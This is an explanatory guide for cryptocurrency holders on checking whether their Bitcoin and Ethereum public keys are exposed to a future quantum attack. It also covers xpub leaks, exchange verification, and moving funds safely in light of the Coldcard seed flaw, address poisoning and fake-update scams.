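The worst advice comes from Index.vn's *Project Eleven warns Bitcoin faces quantum threat by 2030*, which gives addresses beginning with "bc1" as examples of the safer, hashed kind. The prefix should be "bc1q", because "bc1" also covers bc1p addresses, which aren't hashed.

### A check never needs a secret

Checking whether your key is exposed requires only your address, which is public. No legitimate checking tool needs a seed phrase or private key, and anyone who types one into a website should assume that their coins are about to be stolen. The wallet maker Phantom warns users in *Move funds to a new wallet when you need to start over* never to share either with anyone, including people who claim to work for its support desk. This warning matters more than usual now because alarming news about cryptography gives scammers a good excuse to offer fake "exposure checkers".

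Holders should also refuse to connect a wallet and sign a message to "prove ownership" before a check, because the signature would give the website the public key they hope is hidden.

A less obvious mistake is to paste in an extended public key, or xpub. The website am-i.exposed accepts either an xpub or an address and reports how much a wallet's history gives away. Vazertuche (2026), in *Privately running wallet privacy heuristics on your own UTXOs*, a post on a forum for Bitcoin developers, was struck by how many people had pasted their xpub into a public website instead of running the analysis on their own computer. Someone who does this to learn whether the keys are hidden may have just handed all of them to a stranger. It is safer to look up addresses one at a time. (The explorer's operator can still see which addresses a visitor looks up, but that costs privacy and doesn't reveal a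 key.)

### A Bitcoin wallet, address by address

Combining the better guides gives a short procedure:

1. List every address that holds money. The wallet's "receive" screen is the wrong place to look, because it usually offers an unused address, which will pass the check even if all the savings are somewhere else. Many wallets have a separate list of addresses or coins.
2. Read the first four characters. If they are bc1p, the key is exposed and the check is over. If the address starts with 1, 3 or bc1q, continue.
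3. Paste the address into a block explorer and look for any outgoing transaction, or for a "total sent" figure above zero. An unconfirmed payment counts too. For coins from Bitcoin's first years, also look at the output type, since an explorer may show an exposed pay-to-public-key output as an address starting with 1.
4. If the address has only received, consider whether the same key has signed anything elsewhere, for example to sell Bitcoin Cash after the 2017 split.
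5. Think through the leaks that no explorer shows, such as a shared xpub or a signed message.

Suppose Anna set up a wallet in 2022 and now has 1 bitcoin in it. The wallet's address list shows three addresses with money, and she looks up each of them:

| Address | Balance in bitcoin | Payments in | Payments out | Verdict from the ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bc1q… | 0.80 | 4 | 0 | Hidden |
| 3… | 0.15 | 2 | 1 | Exposed |
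| bc1p… | 0.05 | 1 | 0 | Exposed |

The second address is exposed because Anna once used one of its two deposits to pay a bill and left the other there. The third would pass CryptoHow's test because it has sent nothing, and Index.vn's because it starts with bc1.

She finds no further exposure in step 4. Her wallet was created after the Bitcoin Cash split, so its keys never received any of those coins, and she has not imported the keys into other software. So far, 0.2 bitcoins are exposed and 0.8 are hidden, but the 0.8 figure is provisional until she completes step 5.

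### Project Eleven's list

Someone with dozens of addresses must still list them, but may prefer to look them up in a tool instead of doing steps 2 and 3. Drake pointed holders to one such tool, Project Eleven's Bitcoin Risq List. The company's *Tracking quantum vulnerable Bitcoin part 2* describes the current version as a searchable database of Bitcoin addresses whose public keys are visible on the ledger, with each address's balance and the reason its key is exposed. One reason is a "partial spend" like Anna's, in which the owner spends only some of the coins at an address. The tool covers all address types and updates weekly, and its code is open, so outsiders can inspect the method.

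In April 2026 the list included 6,934,064 bitcoins, according to CryptoSlate's *Latest “quantum computer breaks the math behind Bitcoin” headlines massively exaggerate risk*. Babbush and colleagues' estimate from the same spring is very close, which suggests that the list includes most of the exposed coins that can be identified from the ledger.

A positive result is therefore worth taking seriously, but a negative one does not prove that the key is hidden. An address that made a payment yesterday may not appear until the next weekly update. Project Eleven's *Bulletin 14 Arc and the seeds of quantum security* describes QuanBot, the company's automated X account, which reports in real time when coins go to exposed addresses. Few people will find their own payment that way, though. Because the database lists coins at risk, a used address that is now empty may not appear at all. Someone who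 assumed that such an address was safe and moved savings there would be storing them under an exposed key. An explorer is better for checking an empty address because it shows past payments even when the balance is zero.

The list also covers only Bitcoin. It can't show that the same private key has signed something on Ethereum, or that the holder gave an xpub to an accountant.

Other tools that read the same ledger get quite different totals. ChainQuery's *Bitcoin Quantum Exposure* finds only 5,071,264 exposed bitcoins, while Human Rights Foundation's *The Quantum Threat to Bitcoin* gives figures that add up to 6.21 million. The counts were made on different dates, but ChainQuery's total also looks too low because it puts only about 1.06 million bitcoins in the output types that always show the key, and pay-to-public-key outputs alone hold around 1.7 million. ChainQuery must be leaving out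 many of the oldest coins or counting them in another category. A holder who gets a clean result from one tool should still check the address's history, which takes a minute and doesn't depend on anyone's classification.

Project Eleven also has a commercial interest in the answer. Its website offers the lookup with a message for exposed holders, "You are at risk!", and an invitation to download the company's Quantum Vault. The result may be correct, but the holder doesn't need to buy or install anything, since an ordinary transfer to a fresh address of a hashed type puts the funds behind a hidden public key, as Drake wants.

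BitGo, the custodian that told Drake it had offered "bunker mode" since 2013, released its own public checker in August 2026. The checker grew out of tools that BitGo had introduced for institutions a month earlier, according to The Paypers' *BitGo launches public Bitcoin quantum risk checker*. One of those tools helps clients move funds from addresses with exposed keys to new ones. BitGo would hardly have built that tool if none of its clients had exposed keys, so its reply to Drake was probably too confident.

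Project Eleven lets visitors look up any address. If an exchange publishes its addresses, customers can check whether the public keys for its reserves are exposed. If they are, customers can only complain or move their coins elsewhere.

### An Ethereum account, network by network

CryptoHow's single test works better on Ethereum, where all addresses have the same format. The check starts with the account's nonce:

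1. Paste the address into an Ethereum explorer and make sure that it is an ordinary account. If the explorer labels it a contract, such as a Safe, run the check on each owner's address instead.
2. Look for a nonce of zero, which means that the account has never sent a transaction. If the explorer doesn't show the account's nonce, look for any transaction with this address as the sender.
3. Open the token history and look for tokens that left the account.
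4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on every other network where the address has been in use, including test networks. Each network keeps its own nonce.
5. Think through the logins, marketplace orders and other messages that the key may have signed.

In step 2, a transaction marked "nonce: 0" proves that the account has already sent something. Ethereum numbers each account's transactions from zero, so the first one carries the nonce 0, and after it the account's own counter stands at 1. A holder could easily misread the 0 on that transaction as a sign that the key is still hidden.

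The nonce also shows one kind of exposure that doesn't appear in the list of sent transactions. If an owner delegates an account under EIP-7702, the network raises the account's nonce even if someone else submits the authorisation and pays the fee.

The nonce check doesn't catch token permits, so step 3 checks for them. An account with a nonce of zero has never sent a transaction, so if its tokens have left, the owner must have authorised the transfer with a signature. Scammers create worthless tokens, or transfers of zero, that seem to come from a stranger's account, so only a real fall in the balance of a real token counts as evidence.

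Suppose Ben has 12 ether in an account he regards as untouched savings. The explorer shows six incoming payments and a nonce of zero. He repeats the search on Base, Arbitrum and Polygon, the only other networks he has used, and finds a nonce of zero on each, so the account looks fresh at this point.

Then Ben opens his token history on Ethereum. In March, 400 USDC left his account in a transaction that someone else had sent. He remembers trying an exchange app that offered a swap without a network fee. He approved the swap with a signature, which the app submitted for him. That signature is now on the blockchain, and anyone can compute his public key from it.

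Ben's key and all 12 ether are exposed, although he has never sent any ether. Checking only the nonce would have missed this.

The procedure doesn't work for every blockchain. A Solana address is itself a public key, so a Solana holder has no hidden key to check. CryptoHow quotes Jacob Creech of the Solana Foundation as saying that Solana holders don't need bunker mode, because a later upgrade can secure the network's type of key. He may be right that an upgrade can do this, but it won't help holders if someone breaks their keys first.

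### The xpub problem

Zach Herbert of Foundation, which makes hardware wallets, objected to Drake's plan because holders share xpubs with wallet apps, portfolio trackers, multisig partners and tax services, and nothing on a blockchain shows this. A company's database may therefore contain the xpub needed to compute an address's public key, even if that key has never appeared on the blockchain.

People share xpubs for good reasons. A Bitcoin wallet keeps creating new addresses, and a tax service can use the xpub to find all their transactions without being able to spend anything. Partners in a multisig wallet need one another's xpubs because their software must combine everyone's public keys to create each new shared address.

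Sometimes a wallet app shares the xpub without the owner thinking about it. Samourai, a Bitcoin wallet popular with privacy-conscious users, sent their xpubs to its own server by default. After the US authorities seized the company's servers, the privacy educator Seth For Privacy, quoted in No BS Bitcoin's *How to Migrate Samourai Wallet & Implications for Whirlpool Users*, told those users to assume that the government could work out all their past, present and future addresses. He was worried about surveillance, but anyone who holds those xpubs can also get the public keys that bunker mode is supposed to hide, because software has to compute those keys before it can compute the addresses.

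#### How one code reveals many keys

The method is in BIP32, the standard that Pieter Wuille, a Bitcoin developer, wrote in 2012 for growing a whole tree of keys from one seed. An xpub contains a public key K and an extra 256-bit number c, called the chain code. To make public key number i of the next generation, the wallet hashes c, K and i together to get a number tᵢ and computes

Kᵢ = K + tᵢ × G,

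where G is the curve's fixed starting point. Everything on the right-hand side comes from the xpub and the counter i, so anyone who has the xpub can compute K₀, K₁, K₂ and so on, including the keys of addresses that the owner has not used yet. A normal payment doesn't cause this problem. It reveals one Kᵢ but not c, and without c an observer can't compute the rest.

Wuille's standard also includes a second way to derive keys, which he calls hardened, where the wallet puts the parent's private key into the hash instead of the public one. Nobody can do that calculation from an xpub alone, so they can't use it to find any keys below a hardened step.

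Wallets identify each key by a path, which Basis Desk's *HD Wallets and Derivation Paths Explained* (2026) compares to a set of coordinates. A typical path for a bc1q address is m/84'/0'/0'/0/7. The apostrophes mark hardened steps. The third number is the account, and the last two pick out the eighth receiving address within it. The xpub that a tracker asks for normally belongs to the account, so it covers every address under m/84'/0'/0' but none under m/84'/0'/1', the next account from the same seed phrase.

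#### Can a holder reuse the seed phrase?

Drake allows holders to take a fresh address from the same seed phrase. Herbert's objection rules out the simplest way to do this, which is to press "receive" and use the next address in the same account. If a tax service has an xpub for that account on file, the next address was exposed before the wallet displayed it.

The objection doesn't rule out keeping the same seed phrase, because the derivation step between accounts is hardened. If a holder opens a second account in the same wallet, nobody can compute its public keys from the first account's xpub, and the old written backup still works. Drake's allowance is therefore sound as long as "fresh" means a new account whenever anybody else has had the xpub.

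Wuille also warns that someone who has an xpub and any one ordinary (non-hardened) private key descending from it effectively has all the private keys in that part of the tree. He says accounts are hardened to stop a leak in one from spreading to the others or to the master key. A holder who has shared an xpub should therefore count the account's whole balance when judging how much is at risk.

A new account helps only if its xpub stays private, and the software that leaked the first xpub may leak the second in the same way. A Samourai user who had opened another account in the default setup would have gained no protection. Someone in that position needs different software or a private server but can keep the same seed phrase.

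If an Ethereum xpub leaks, opening a new account avoids the exposure in Ledger Live but not in MetaMask, because the two wallets derive their accounts differently. Ethereum holders also have less reason to share an xpub, because most use only one or two addresses and can give a tracker those addresses instead.

The verdict on Anna's bc1q address changes because in 2024 she gave a tax service the xpub of the account that contains it. The public key protecting her 0.8 bitcoins there is still hidden from anyone who reads only the ledger, but the tax service can compute it, and so can anyone who copies the service's files. She can keep her seed phrase and open a new account, but she can't treat the old address as fresh.

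Her 0.8 bitcoins are still safer than the other 0.2, because a thief would need the tax service's files. It is hard to estimate how much safer they are. A service with 100,000 customers has 100,000 xpubs in one place, and those records would become worth stealing if someone broke ECDSA. Copies may also be in old backups or a retired accountant's e-mail account.

A holder cannot take back an xpub after sharing it, and no register lists who has a copy. The best a holder can do is go through the likely recipients and search old e-mails and notes for codes starting with xpub, ypub or zpub. Wallet descriptors, lines of text that tell software how to rebuild a wallet's addresses, usually contain an xpub too. Geudens notes that the draft of *BIP 360*, the proposed replacement for Taproot, warns that xpubs and descriptors both reveal vulnerable keys. If the search is inconclusive, opening a new account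 is easier than continuing to wonder whether someone has the xpub.

### Exchanges and the European rules

In the European Union, an exchange may have asked for a signature or an xpub. Regulation (EU) 2023/1113 requires exchanges to assess whether a customer owns or controls a self-hosted address, meaning one outside an exchange, for certain transfers above €1,000. According to Geudens, the European Banking Authority accepts a small transfer of a set amount, a digital signature, a display of the address and other sufficiently reliable methods. An exchange can then put the address on an approved list for future transfers.

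The small transfer is the worst method for keeping the public key hidden, because the customer sends it from the address being checked, which publishes the key on the blockchain. A signed message reveals the key to the exchange but doesn't publish it on the blockchain. An xpub isn't published there either, but it gives the exchange every public key in the account. Displaying the address reveals only the address, so anyone who plans to keep savings at that address is better off asking for this method first.

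Coinbase's instructions for European customers show how the first method can go wrong. They tell customers to make the test payment from the wallet address that needs verifying, then suggest sending later withdrawals to the same address to avoid another test. A customer who followed this advice and withdrew 0.02 bitcoins a month for two years would have 0.48 bitcoins protected by a key that was public before the first withdrawal arrived. Coinbase acknowledges in the instructions that Bitcoin wallets change addresses to protect privacy. Customers can also avoid repeated tests by submitting an xpub, which avoids the public exposure but shows the exchange the whole account.

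A block explorer would show the test payment but not the signature or the xpub, so European customers need to remember which method they used or check their correspondence with the exchange.

Geudens argues that the rules conflict with the only precaution Bitcoin holders have. The conflict is real, but his title overstates it. The regulation requires evidence of control over an address, but it doesn't require anyone to publish a key or hand over an xpub. Much of the damage in his example comes from Coinbase's convenient shortcut. A customer can also prove control of one address to the exchange and keep the savings at another that the exchange has never seen, as long as the two don't share an account whose xpub the exchange has.

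Exchanges also lose data to hackers. According to Bitcoin Magazine, the exchange Bithumb said an October hack had exposed passports, bank accounts and wallet addresses. The addresses alone don't reveal hidden keys, but a similar theft could also take the signatures and xpubs that an exchange collects to verify its customers.

### Reading the signs

| Sign | What it means | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
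| Bitcoin address starts with bc1p | Exposed since the first deposit | None |
| Explorer gives the output type as pay-to-public-key or bare multisig | Exposed since the first deposit | None |
| Address starting with 1, 3 or bc1q has sent a payment | Exposed | Practically none |
| Address starting with 1, 3 or bc1q has only received | Its own history doesn't show the key | A shared xpub, a signed message, or the same key in use elsewhere |
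| Address does not appear in Project Eleven's list | The last weekly update found no exposed coins there | A recent payment, an emptied address, or any leak outside Bitcoin's ledger |
| Ethereum account has a nonce above zero on any network | Exposed on all of them | None for an ordinary account |
| Nonce is zero, but real tokens have left the account | Exposed by a signed permit | Whether the entry is a forgery; check that the balance fell |
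| Nonce is zero on every network and no tokens have left | No transaction from the account has exposed the key | Logins, marketplace orders, approvals for a shared wallet, forgotten networks |
| Owner has shared an account's xpub | Every key in that account is exposed to the recipient, including unused ones | Who else has a copy |
| An exchange has a message signed with the key | Exposed to the exchange | Whether its records have leaked |
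| An exchange holds the coins | The customer has no key to check | Whether the exchange hides its own keys |

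## Moving funds and keeping the new key hidden

Anna needs to move her bitcoins to a new address, and Ben needs to do the same with his ether. Each can do this with an ordinary payment to an address of their own, which at present costs almost nothing. On 29 November 2026, the price ticker on Basis Desk's *How Bitcoin Blocks Are Built* (2026) showed a Bitcoin fee of 1 satoshi (a hundred-millionth of a bitcoin) per virtual byte, a measure of a transaction's size. A simple transfer between two bc1q addresses takes up about 110 virtual bytes, so it cost about 7 cents. The ticker also showed an Ethereum fee of 0.11 gwei (billionths of an ether) per unit of gas, a measure of the work the network has to do. A plain ether transfer uses 21,000 units of gas, so it cost less than half a cent.

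Fees had been two to three times as high five days earlier, according to the ticker on Basis Desk's *Coldcard Postmortem Details 5-Year Bitcoin Flaw* (2026), but even then neither transfer cost more than 15 cents. EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Mining Difficulty Rises 7.61% as Weak Fees Pressure Miners* (2026) reported on 27 November that demand for block space was weak and that fees supplied less than 1% of miners' rewards. These figures predate the alarm of early December. Each Bitcoin block has a fixed capacity, and when more transactions are waiting than will fit, miners generally take the highest fee rates first, according to EconoTimes' *Bitcoin’s Block-Weight Cap Makes Transaction Fees Key to Confirmation* (2026). If every holder with an exposed key tried to move funds in the same week, a place in the next block could cost many times more.

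While fees stay this low, the main drawback of moving funds is the risk of a mistake. Vitalik Buterin, who did not tell anyone to scramble, said he had lost more money to botched migrations than to all hacks. He is only one person, and he probably guards his keys unusually well, so hackers may have taken less from him than from others. But he still lost money by moving funds, even though he knows more about wallets than almost anybody.

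### The order of the steps

The most careful public instructions date from last summer, when owners of a hardware wallet called Coldcard had to move their savings because of a flaw in the device. Bitcoin Well's *Is your COLDCARD wallet affected?* sets out a sequence that also works for bunker mode, with a few changes:

1. Decide what to move. Start with the largest balance behind any one exposed key, and leave everyday spending money where it is.
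2. Choose where the new key will come from: the same seed phrase, a new one, or a new device.
3. Create an address of a hashed type. On Bitcoin, look for bc1q at the start. On Ethereum, any ordinary account that has never signed anything will do. Read the address from the hardware wallet's own screen and compare all of it with what the computer shows, because malware can change the computer's version.
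4. Test the backup while the new wallet is still empty.
5. Send a small amount to the new address and wait for it to arrive.
6. Send the rest, emptying each old address completely.
7. Write down what is where, and keep the old backup.

The record in step 7 should give the network, the address, the account number within the wallet, and which seed phrase or device controls it. It should also list anyone who has received an xpub and mark old addresses as retired. The seed phrase itself belongs somewhere else, since a thief who found both would know where the funds are and be able to spend them. The old backup remains useful because a client or employer may keep paying the old address for months.

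Step 2 depends on what the owner distrusts:

| Source of the new key | When it is enough | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Next address in the same account | Nobody else has had the account's xpub | An xpub the owner has forgotten sharing |
| New account under the same seed phrase | The wallet generated the phrase properly and nobody else has seen it | Some wallets show only the first account after a restore; in MetaMask, a leaked xpub covers new accounts too |
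| New seed phrase on the same device | The old phrase may be weak or known to others, but the device is now sound | Confusing the two backups |
| New device and new seed phrase | The owner no longer trusts the old device | Counterfeits, and mistakes on unfamiliar equipment |

A new account under the old seed phrase suits most people, but it would have been useless to the Coldcard owners.

### When the private key is the weak point

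On 29 July 2026, thieves began emptying Bitcoin addresses whose owners had generated their seed phrases on Coldcard wallets, made by the Canadian company Coinkite. Coinkite's post *Adding to the Public Record on Our Ongoing Investigation* explains that the wallets should have taken their random numbers from a hardware component. In March 2021, an error in linking two parts of the firmware made them use a much more predictable software generator instead, although the hardware component still worked. At least 15 independent reviews missed the error over five years, according to CoinLab's *Coinkite Publishes Coldcard Postmortem* (2026).

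A proper seed phrase is one of at least 2¹²⁸ possibilities, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Coinkite estimates that the flaw left about 2⁴⁰ possibilities, or 1.1 trillion, on two older models, the Mk2 and Mk3. Computers can work through that many, so the thieves regenerated private keys on their own machines without touching anybody's device.

The thieves guessed private keys and computed the public key and address from each one, which is the easy direction. They didn't need to see a public key on the ledger or solve the discrete logarithm problem. A Coldcard owner who had never spent a coin or shared an xpub was as easy to rob as one who spent coins every week. Bunker mode doesn't protect a private key that can be guessed, because it only hides the public key.

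Drake's rule that a fresh address may come from the same seed phrase also fails here, because a thief who has regenerated the phrase can compute all its addresses. Installing the corrected firmware does not fix an old phrase either. Bitcoin Well makes this point under the heading "Updating is not migrating" and cites a warning from engineers at the payments company Block that a weak phrase stays weak when its owner restores it on another brand of wallet.

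Coinkite exempts owners who added at least 50 private dice rolls when they created their seed phrase. The arithmetic supports this, since each roll of a fair die supplies log₂ 6, or about 2.58, bits of randomness, and 50 rolls supply about 129 bits without any help from the device. Coinkite also treats a strong, unique passphrase, an extra secret added to the seed phrase, as a real barrier. Bitcoin Well is more cautious and tells passphrase users to move anyway, though less urgently. That seems right, since few people can be sure that a passphrase they invented is strong.

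Coinkite estimates that seeds from the newer models (Mk4, Mk5 and Q) have about 72 bits of entropy. Block calculates that a component meant to strengthen those seeds contributes at most 32 bits, and nobody has publicly reconciled the two analyses. Bitcoin Optech (2026), a technical newsletter, advises owners to treat any seed from an affected device as compromised unless they added dice rolls.

The published totals for the thefts differ slightly. The Block's *New Bitcoin addresses jump as Coldcard exploit pushes users to move funds* (2026) gave at least 1,816 bitcoins on 11 August, worth about $116 million. In November, Basis Desk reported 1,789, and CoinLab cited a count of 1,778.84 by the research arm of the crypto firm Galaxy. The best estimate is about 1,780 to 1,790 bitcoins, or about $114 million at The Block's August price, because the two November figures are within 1% of each other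 and analysts had had months to separate the thieves' transactions from ordinary ones.

Galaxy's count covers more than 8,600 addresses, averaging only 0.2 bitcoins each. Nothing like "Satoshi's shield" protected these people, because once the thieves could generate keys easily, they had no reason to target only the rich.

### Testing the wallet without signing

To test a backup, the owner erases the new wallet, restores it from the written words, and checks that the receiving address and the wallet's fingerprint, a short code that identifies it, are the same as before. Restoring on a second device also works. Without this test, a faulty backup can go unnoticed for years, because the device keeps working from its own memory until it breaks.

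A seed phrase has a built-in check that lets wallets reject most copying errors, but a passphrase does not. Coinkite warns, in advice summarised by Bitcoin Well, that even a mistyped passphrase opens a valid wallet. Someone who sets "Lisbon1987" but writes down "Lisbon1978" will later restore an empty wallet that looks normal. Comparing the wallets' fingerprints before any money arrives catches this mistake.

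The next step is to send a small payment to the new address. In bunker mode, it is a serious mistake to send that payment back out to prove that the money isn't stuck, as many careful people would, because the outgoing payment reveals the public key of the address that is about to hold the savings. A successful restore already proves that the money can be spent, without requiring a signature, because if the written words produce the same address, they also produce its private key.

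Anyone who still wants to test an outgoing payment can do so from a different address in the same wallet. A Bitcoin holder can send the test money to one address, spend it from there, and send the savings to another. An Ethereum holder needs a separate account for the test.

It is also safer to send the test payment from an address whose public key is already exposed. Anna has 0.8 bitcoins at an address that has never sent a payment, although a tax service can compute its public key. Sending the test payment from there would publish that key while most of the money was still at that address. Her bc1p address already shows its key, so she sends 0.001 bitcoins from that one.

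After the test payment arrives, Anna sends everything else in a single transaction, including all four deposits that make up the 0.8. Observers can then see that her old addresses belong to the same person. For a few cents more, she could avoid that by sending the funds from each old address separately, each to its own new address.

### Paying someone from a Bitcoin address

Ignoring fees, Anna's new address now holds two deposits, one of 0.001 bitcoins and one of 0.999. Some months later she owes a builder 0.1 bitcoins. A single Bitcoin transaction can spend both deposits, pay the builder 0.1 and send the other 0.9 to a fresh address. This exposes the public key of the address she spent from but empties that address at the same time, so she has nothing left there to sweep.

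Like the freelancer with three deposits, she has to make sure the wallet spends everything at the address and doesn't return the change there. Many wallets let the user pick which deposits to spend, through a feature with a name such as "coin control".

A new change address can still be the wrong type. Bitcoin Core, the most widely used software for running a Bitcoin node, can create a Taproot change address when the payee's address is Taproot. Matching types make it harder for outsiders to tell the change from the payment, but the Taproot address exposes the change's public key at once. If Anna can't choose the address type in her wallet, she can add a bc1q address of her own as a second recipient and send all of the change there.

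She could also have spread her savings over five addresses with 0.2 bitcoins in each. Paying the builder would then expose the key of one address, and the other 0.8 bitcoins would not have to move. This would limit the damage from a mistake with the change, but she would have more addresses to look after.

### Paying someone from an Ethereum account

An ordinary Ethereum transfer has one recipient and leaves the rest of the balance in the sending account. Suppose Ben keeps 10 ether in a new account that has never signed anything. Paying someone 1 ether exposes the account's public key while the other 9 are still there, so he needs a second transaction to sweep them to another fresh account. If he prepares both transactions in advance, they can enter the same block or neighbouring ones, but if he delays the sweep, the 9 ether may remain for days in an account whose public key is exposed.

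Ben can do better by reversing the order. He first sends almost 9 ether to the fresh account, keeping 1 ether for the bill and enough for the second fee, and then pays the bill.

| | Behind an exposed key if he pays first | Behind an exposed key if he sweeps first |
|---|---|---|
| Before either transaction | 0 ether | 0 ether |
| Between the two | 9 ether | 1 ether |
| After both | 0 ether | 0 ether |

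If breaking a key takes a week, either order is safe as long as Ben finishes the same day. But sweeping first costs no more, and it protects most of the money if he gets interrupted. An account delegated under EIP-7702 could do both in one transaction, but Ben would have to trust the code he delegates to, which is a lot of risk to take on to save a few seconds.

If Ben pays 1 ether a month, he can send 3 ether to a separate spending account each quarter. He then uses up only four savings accounts a year, and the spending account, whose key is exposed, never holds more than 3 ether.

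### Tokens, stakes and loans

Each token needs its own transfer, and the account that holds the token normally has to pay the fee in ether. Someone who moves all the ether first will have to send some back to the old account before they can move the tokens.

Suppose an old account holds ether and three tokens. A typical token transfer uses about 65,000 units of gas, so moving all three would have cost around 4 cents on 29 November. Keeping 0.01 ether in the old account, worth about $16 that day, would cover the transfers even if the gas price rose to 50 gwei. The owner can then move the most valuable asset first, whether it is ether or a token, and send the last of the ether at the end. The new account also needs some ether, because it can't send its tokens without it.

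When tokens move to a new account, the permissions their owner has granted to apps don't carry over. This is a small benefit, as long as the owner doesn't grant them again.

Staked ether takes longer to move because the owner has to request its release and join a queue. The wait depends on how many other validators are leaving. Lending services often give depositors a receipt token that can be transferred like any other, but if the deposit secures a loan, the owner must first repay some or all of the loan.

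It therefore makes sense to start with whatever takes longest and to leave a little ether in the old account for fees. Otherwise, an owner who thinks the move is finished after the first sweep may not notice when the stake, perhaps the largest sum, arrives at the exposed withdrawal address three weeks later.

### An address that looks right

Sending funds to a valid address that belongs to a thief is now a greater danger than mistyping an address. Bitcoin addresses contain check characters, so wallets reject nearly all mistyped ones. Ethereum addresses have a weaker check, encoded in the pattern of capital letters, which is lost if somebody writes the address in lower case.

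In address poisoning, a thief plants a look-alike address in the victim's transaction history and hopes the victim will copy it. The procedure above gives the thief a good opportunity, because after a successful test payment the holder may copy the destination from the history for the main transfer. Taking the address from the device again is safer.

Users of Electrum, a popular Bitcoin wallet, faced a more elaborate trick in October. Electrum gets information about a user's payments from a server instead of downloading the whole ledger. Onchain Diary's *Electrum 4.8.3* describes how a malicious server held back a user's genuine payment and sent the wallet a different one, which paid the thief. The false payment had no valid signature, but the wallet didn't check for one and displayed the payment as pending. When the user tried to raise the fee on the payment that seemed stuck, the wallet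 signed the thief's version.

In both reported cases, the last four characters of the thief's address matched those of the intended address. Each character in a bc1q address has 32 possible values, so a computer finds such a match after about a million tries on average. One user noticed the swap before signing, and the other lost money. Electrum released a fix, version 4.8.3, on 24 October.

People often raise a transaction's fee during a migration, especially when many are moving funds at once and low-fee payments get stuck. Raising the fee creates a new transaction, so the owner needs to check the full address again. A hardware wallet helps because it shows the recipient's address on its own screen, but only if the owner reads more than the last four characters.

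### Fake updates and fake devices

Scammers use fake security updates as well as fake exposure checkers. Stone (2026), in *Trust Wallet, BNB Chain and PancakeSwap Say PHP2Shell Doesn't Touch Them*, reports that attackers compromised the Trust Wallet browser extension in December 2025 and took about $7 million from 2,596 wallets. A fake Trust Wallet site then asked users for their recovery phrases, supposedly for a scheduled security update. Stone lists a request for a signature to "migrate" funds as another sign of a scam.

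Bunker mode is well suited to this kind of fraud because the genuine advice is also to move money to an address that has never been used. In a real migration, the owner creates that address in their own wallet and sends an ordinary payment to it. Nobody else needs to provide an address, collect a seed phrase or "upgrade" the account.

Buying a new device for the move adds the risk of getting a counterfeit. On 20 October, the hardware wallet maker Keystone found that an attacker had broken into its website and obtained the secret key its devices use to prove they are genuine. To check a device, the owner normally scans a code from Keystone's website, and the device uses the key to produce the right answer. According to The Hacker News' *Keystone to Destroy 18,835 Hardware Wallets After Hackers Steal Device Verification Key* (2026), a counterfeit with a copy of the key could now pass this test.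 Keystone is destroying 18,835 unsold devices because it cannot replace the key in a finished one.

The stolen key is not used to create seed phrases or sign payments, so the theft did not weaken genuine devices. Keystone has reported no counterfeits, but a counterfeit could give its buyer a seed phrase that the thief already knows. Savings held under that phrase would be as easy to steal as the Coldcard owners' coins, however well their public keys were hidden. The attacker also took 25,964 buyers' records, including names and shipping addresses, which would help anyone who wanted to send fake "replacement" devices to real customers.

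Keystone considers a device that arrived before 20 October genuine if it passes the test. Owners of later devices with the old key should contact the company before using them. But 20 October is only the day Keystone discovered the break-in, and it has not said when the attacker first got in, so passing the test may not prove that an earlier device is genuine. A buyer who is in no hurry to move funds can wait for a device with the new key.

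### Moving in a hurry

The Coldcard owners had to move their funds quickly. One of the thieves' addresses took in 594 bitcoins, according to AkitaOnRails' *URGENT* (2026). Grigera Naón (2026), in *Bitcoin owners rocked by $116 million hack*, put the total at $116 million by 3 August, five days after the thefts began. The Block reported the same figure eight days later, so most of the money had evidently gone in those first five days. Bitcoin Optech noted that several developers had immediately reproduced the attack with help from advanced AI models, so owners had to assume that other thieves could do the same.

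Coinkite's instructions changed while people were following them. The company disclosed the flaw on 30 July but didn't add the Mk2 to its warning until 1 August, so an Mk2 owner who read the first version might have thought they didn't need to do anything. Coinkite released corrected firmware in two separate series, and a higher version number in one series did not mean that the firmware contained the fix. Meanwhile, AkitaOnRails warned owners not to type their seed words into websites that offered to check their Coldcards.

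Coinkite had destroyed its remaining stock and stopped shipping, and it later referred impatient customers to other manufacturers. Owners with a single older device could still move their coins, but they had to restore the old and new seed phrases on it one at a time. Anyone who erased the old phrase before checking its written backup could lose all their coins.

Many Coldcard owners did move their funds. The number of new Bitcoin addresses rose from about 260,000 to more than 330,000 in a week, which The Block attributes partly to them. Nobody has counted how many coins they lost through mistakes during the move. Coinkite had matched 242 customer accounts to reported losses by mid-November, but it expects the true number to be higher. Some owners of weak seeds may still not have moved their funds.

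Holders worried about ECDSA have more time and can complete the first four steps of the procedure without moving a coin or exposing a key.

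## What a hidden key does not protect, and how funds could leave

Anna and Ben can leave their savings behind hidden public keys for years, but every payment from those addresses reveals the public key while the coins are still there. A thief who finds the private key quickly enough could take the coins before the payment goes through.

### A week or nine minutes

If breaking a key takes a week, as in Drake's definition, only at-rest attacks are possible. These target keys that stay exposed for days or longer, and sweeping the funds promptly defeats them. In an on-spend attack, as Babbush and colleagues call it, the attacker must find the private key before the payment enters a block.

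A fast quantum computer would be much more dangerous. Babbush and colleagues estimate that a large enough superconducting quantum computer would take 18 to 23 minutes to find one private key on secp256k1. Half of that work is the same for every key, so a thief could do it in advance and finish 9 to 12 minutes after seeing the public key. Trapped-ion and neutral-atom machines are hundreds of times slower, and the first of them could probably carry out only at-rest attacks.

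Bitcoin blocks arrive at random, ten minutes apart on average, so the chance of waiting more than t minutes for the next one is e^(−t/10). For nine minutes this is e^(−0.9), or 41%.

| Time to find one private key | Chance that no Bitcoin block arrives first |
|---|---|
| A week | Practically zero |
| 1 hour | 0.25% |
| 30 minutes | 5% |
| 9 minutes | 41% |
| 1 minute | 90% |

These figures assume that the owner's payment enters the next block and that the thief's forged payment replaces it as soon as the key is known. A thief could improve their odds by flooding the queue with high-fee transactions to delay the owner's payment.

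Ethereum would be less vulnerable to a nine-minute attack because it processes most transactions in less than a minute. Babbush and colleagues think early quantum computers are unlikely to intercept payments there. Ben could still send his sweep and his payment together and have both processed in time, but Anna would be taking a serious risk with each Bitcoin payment.

Paying and sweeping in one transaction would not protect Anna against an attack this fast. The thief would replace the whole transaction and take everything it was moving, including the change. Spreading her savings over five addresses would be safer, because each payment would then put only a fifth of them at risk.

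A fast attack still can't begin until somebody reveals the public key, so coins that aren't moved remain safe, but their owner can't spend them safely. Bunker mode therefore lets holders keep making payments, and most importantly get their money out at the end, only if the first break is slow.

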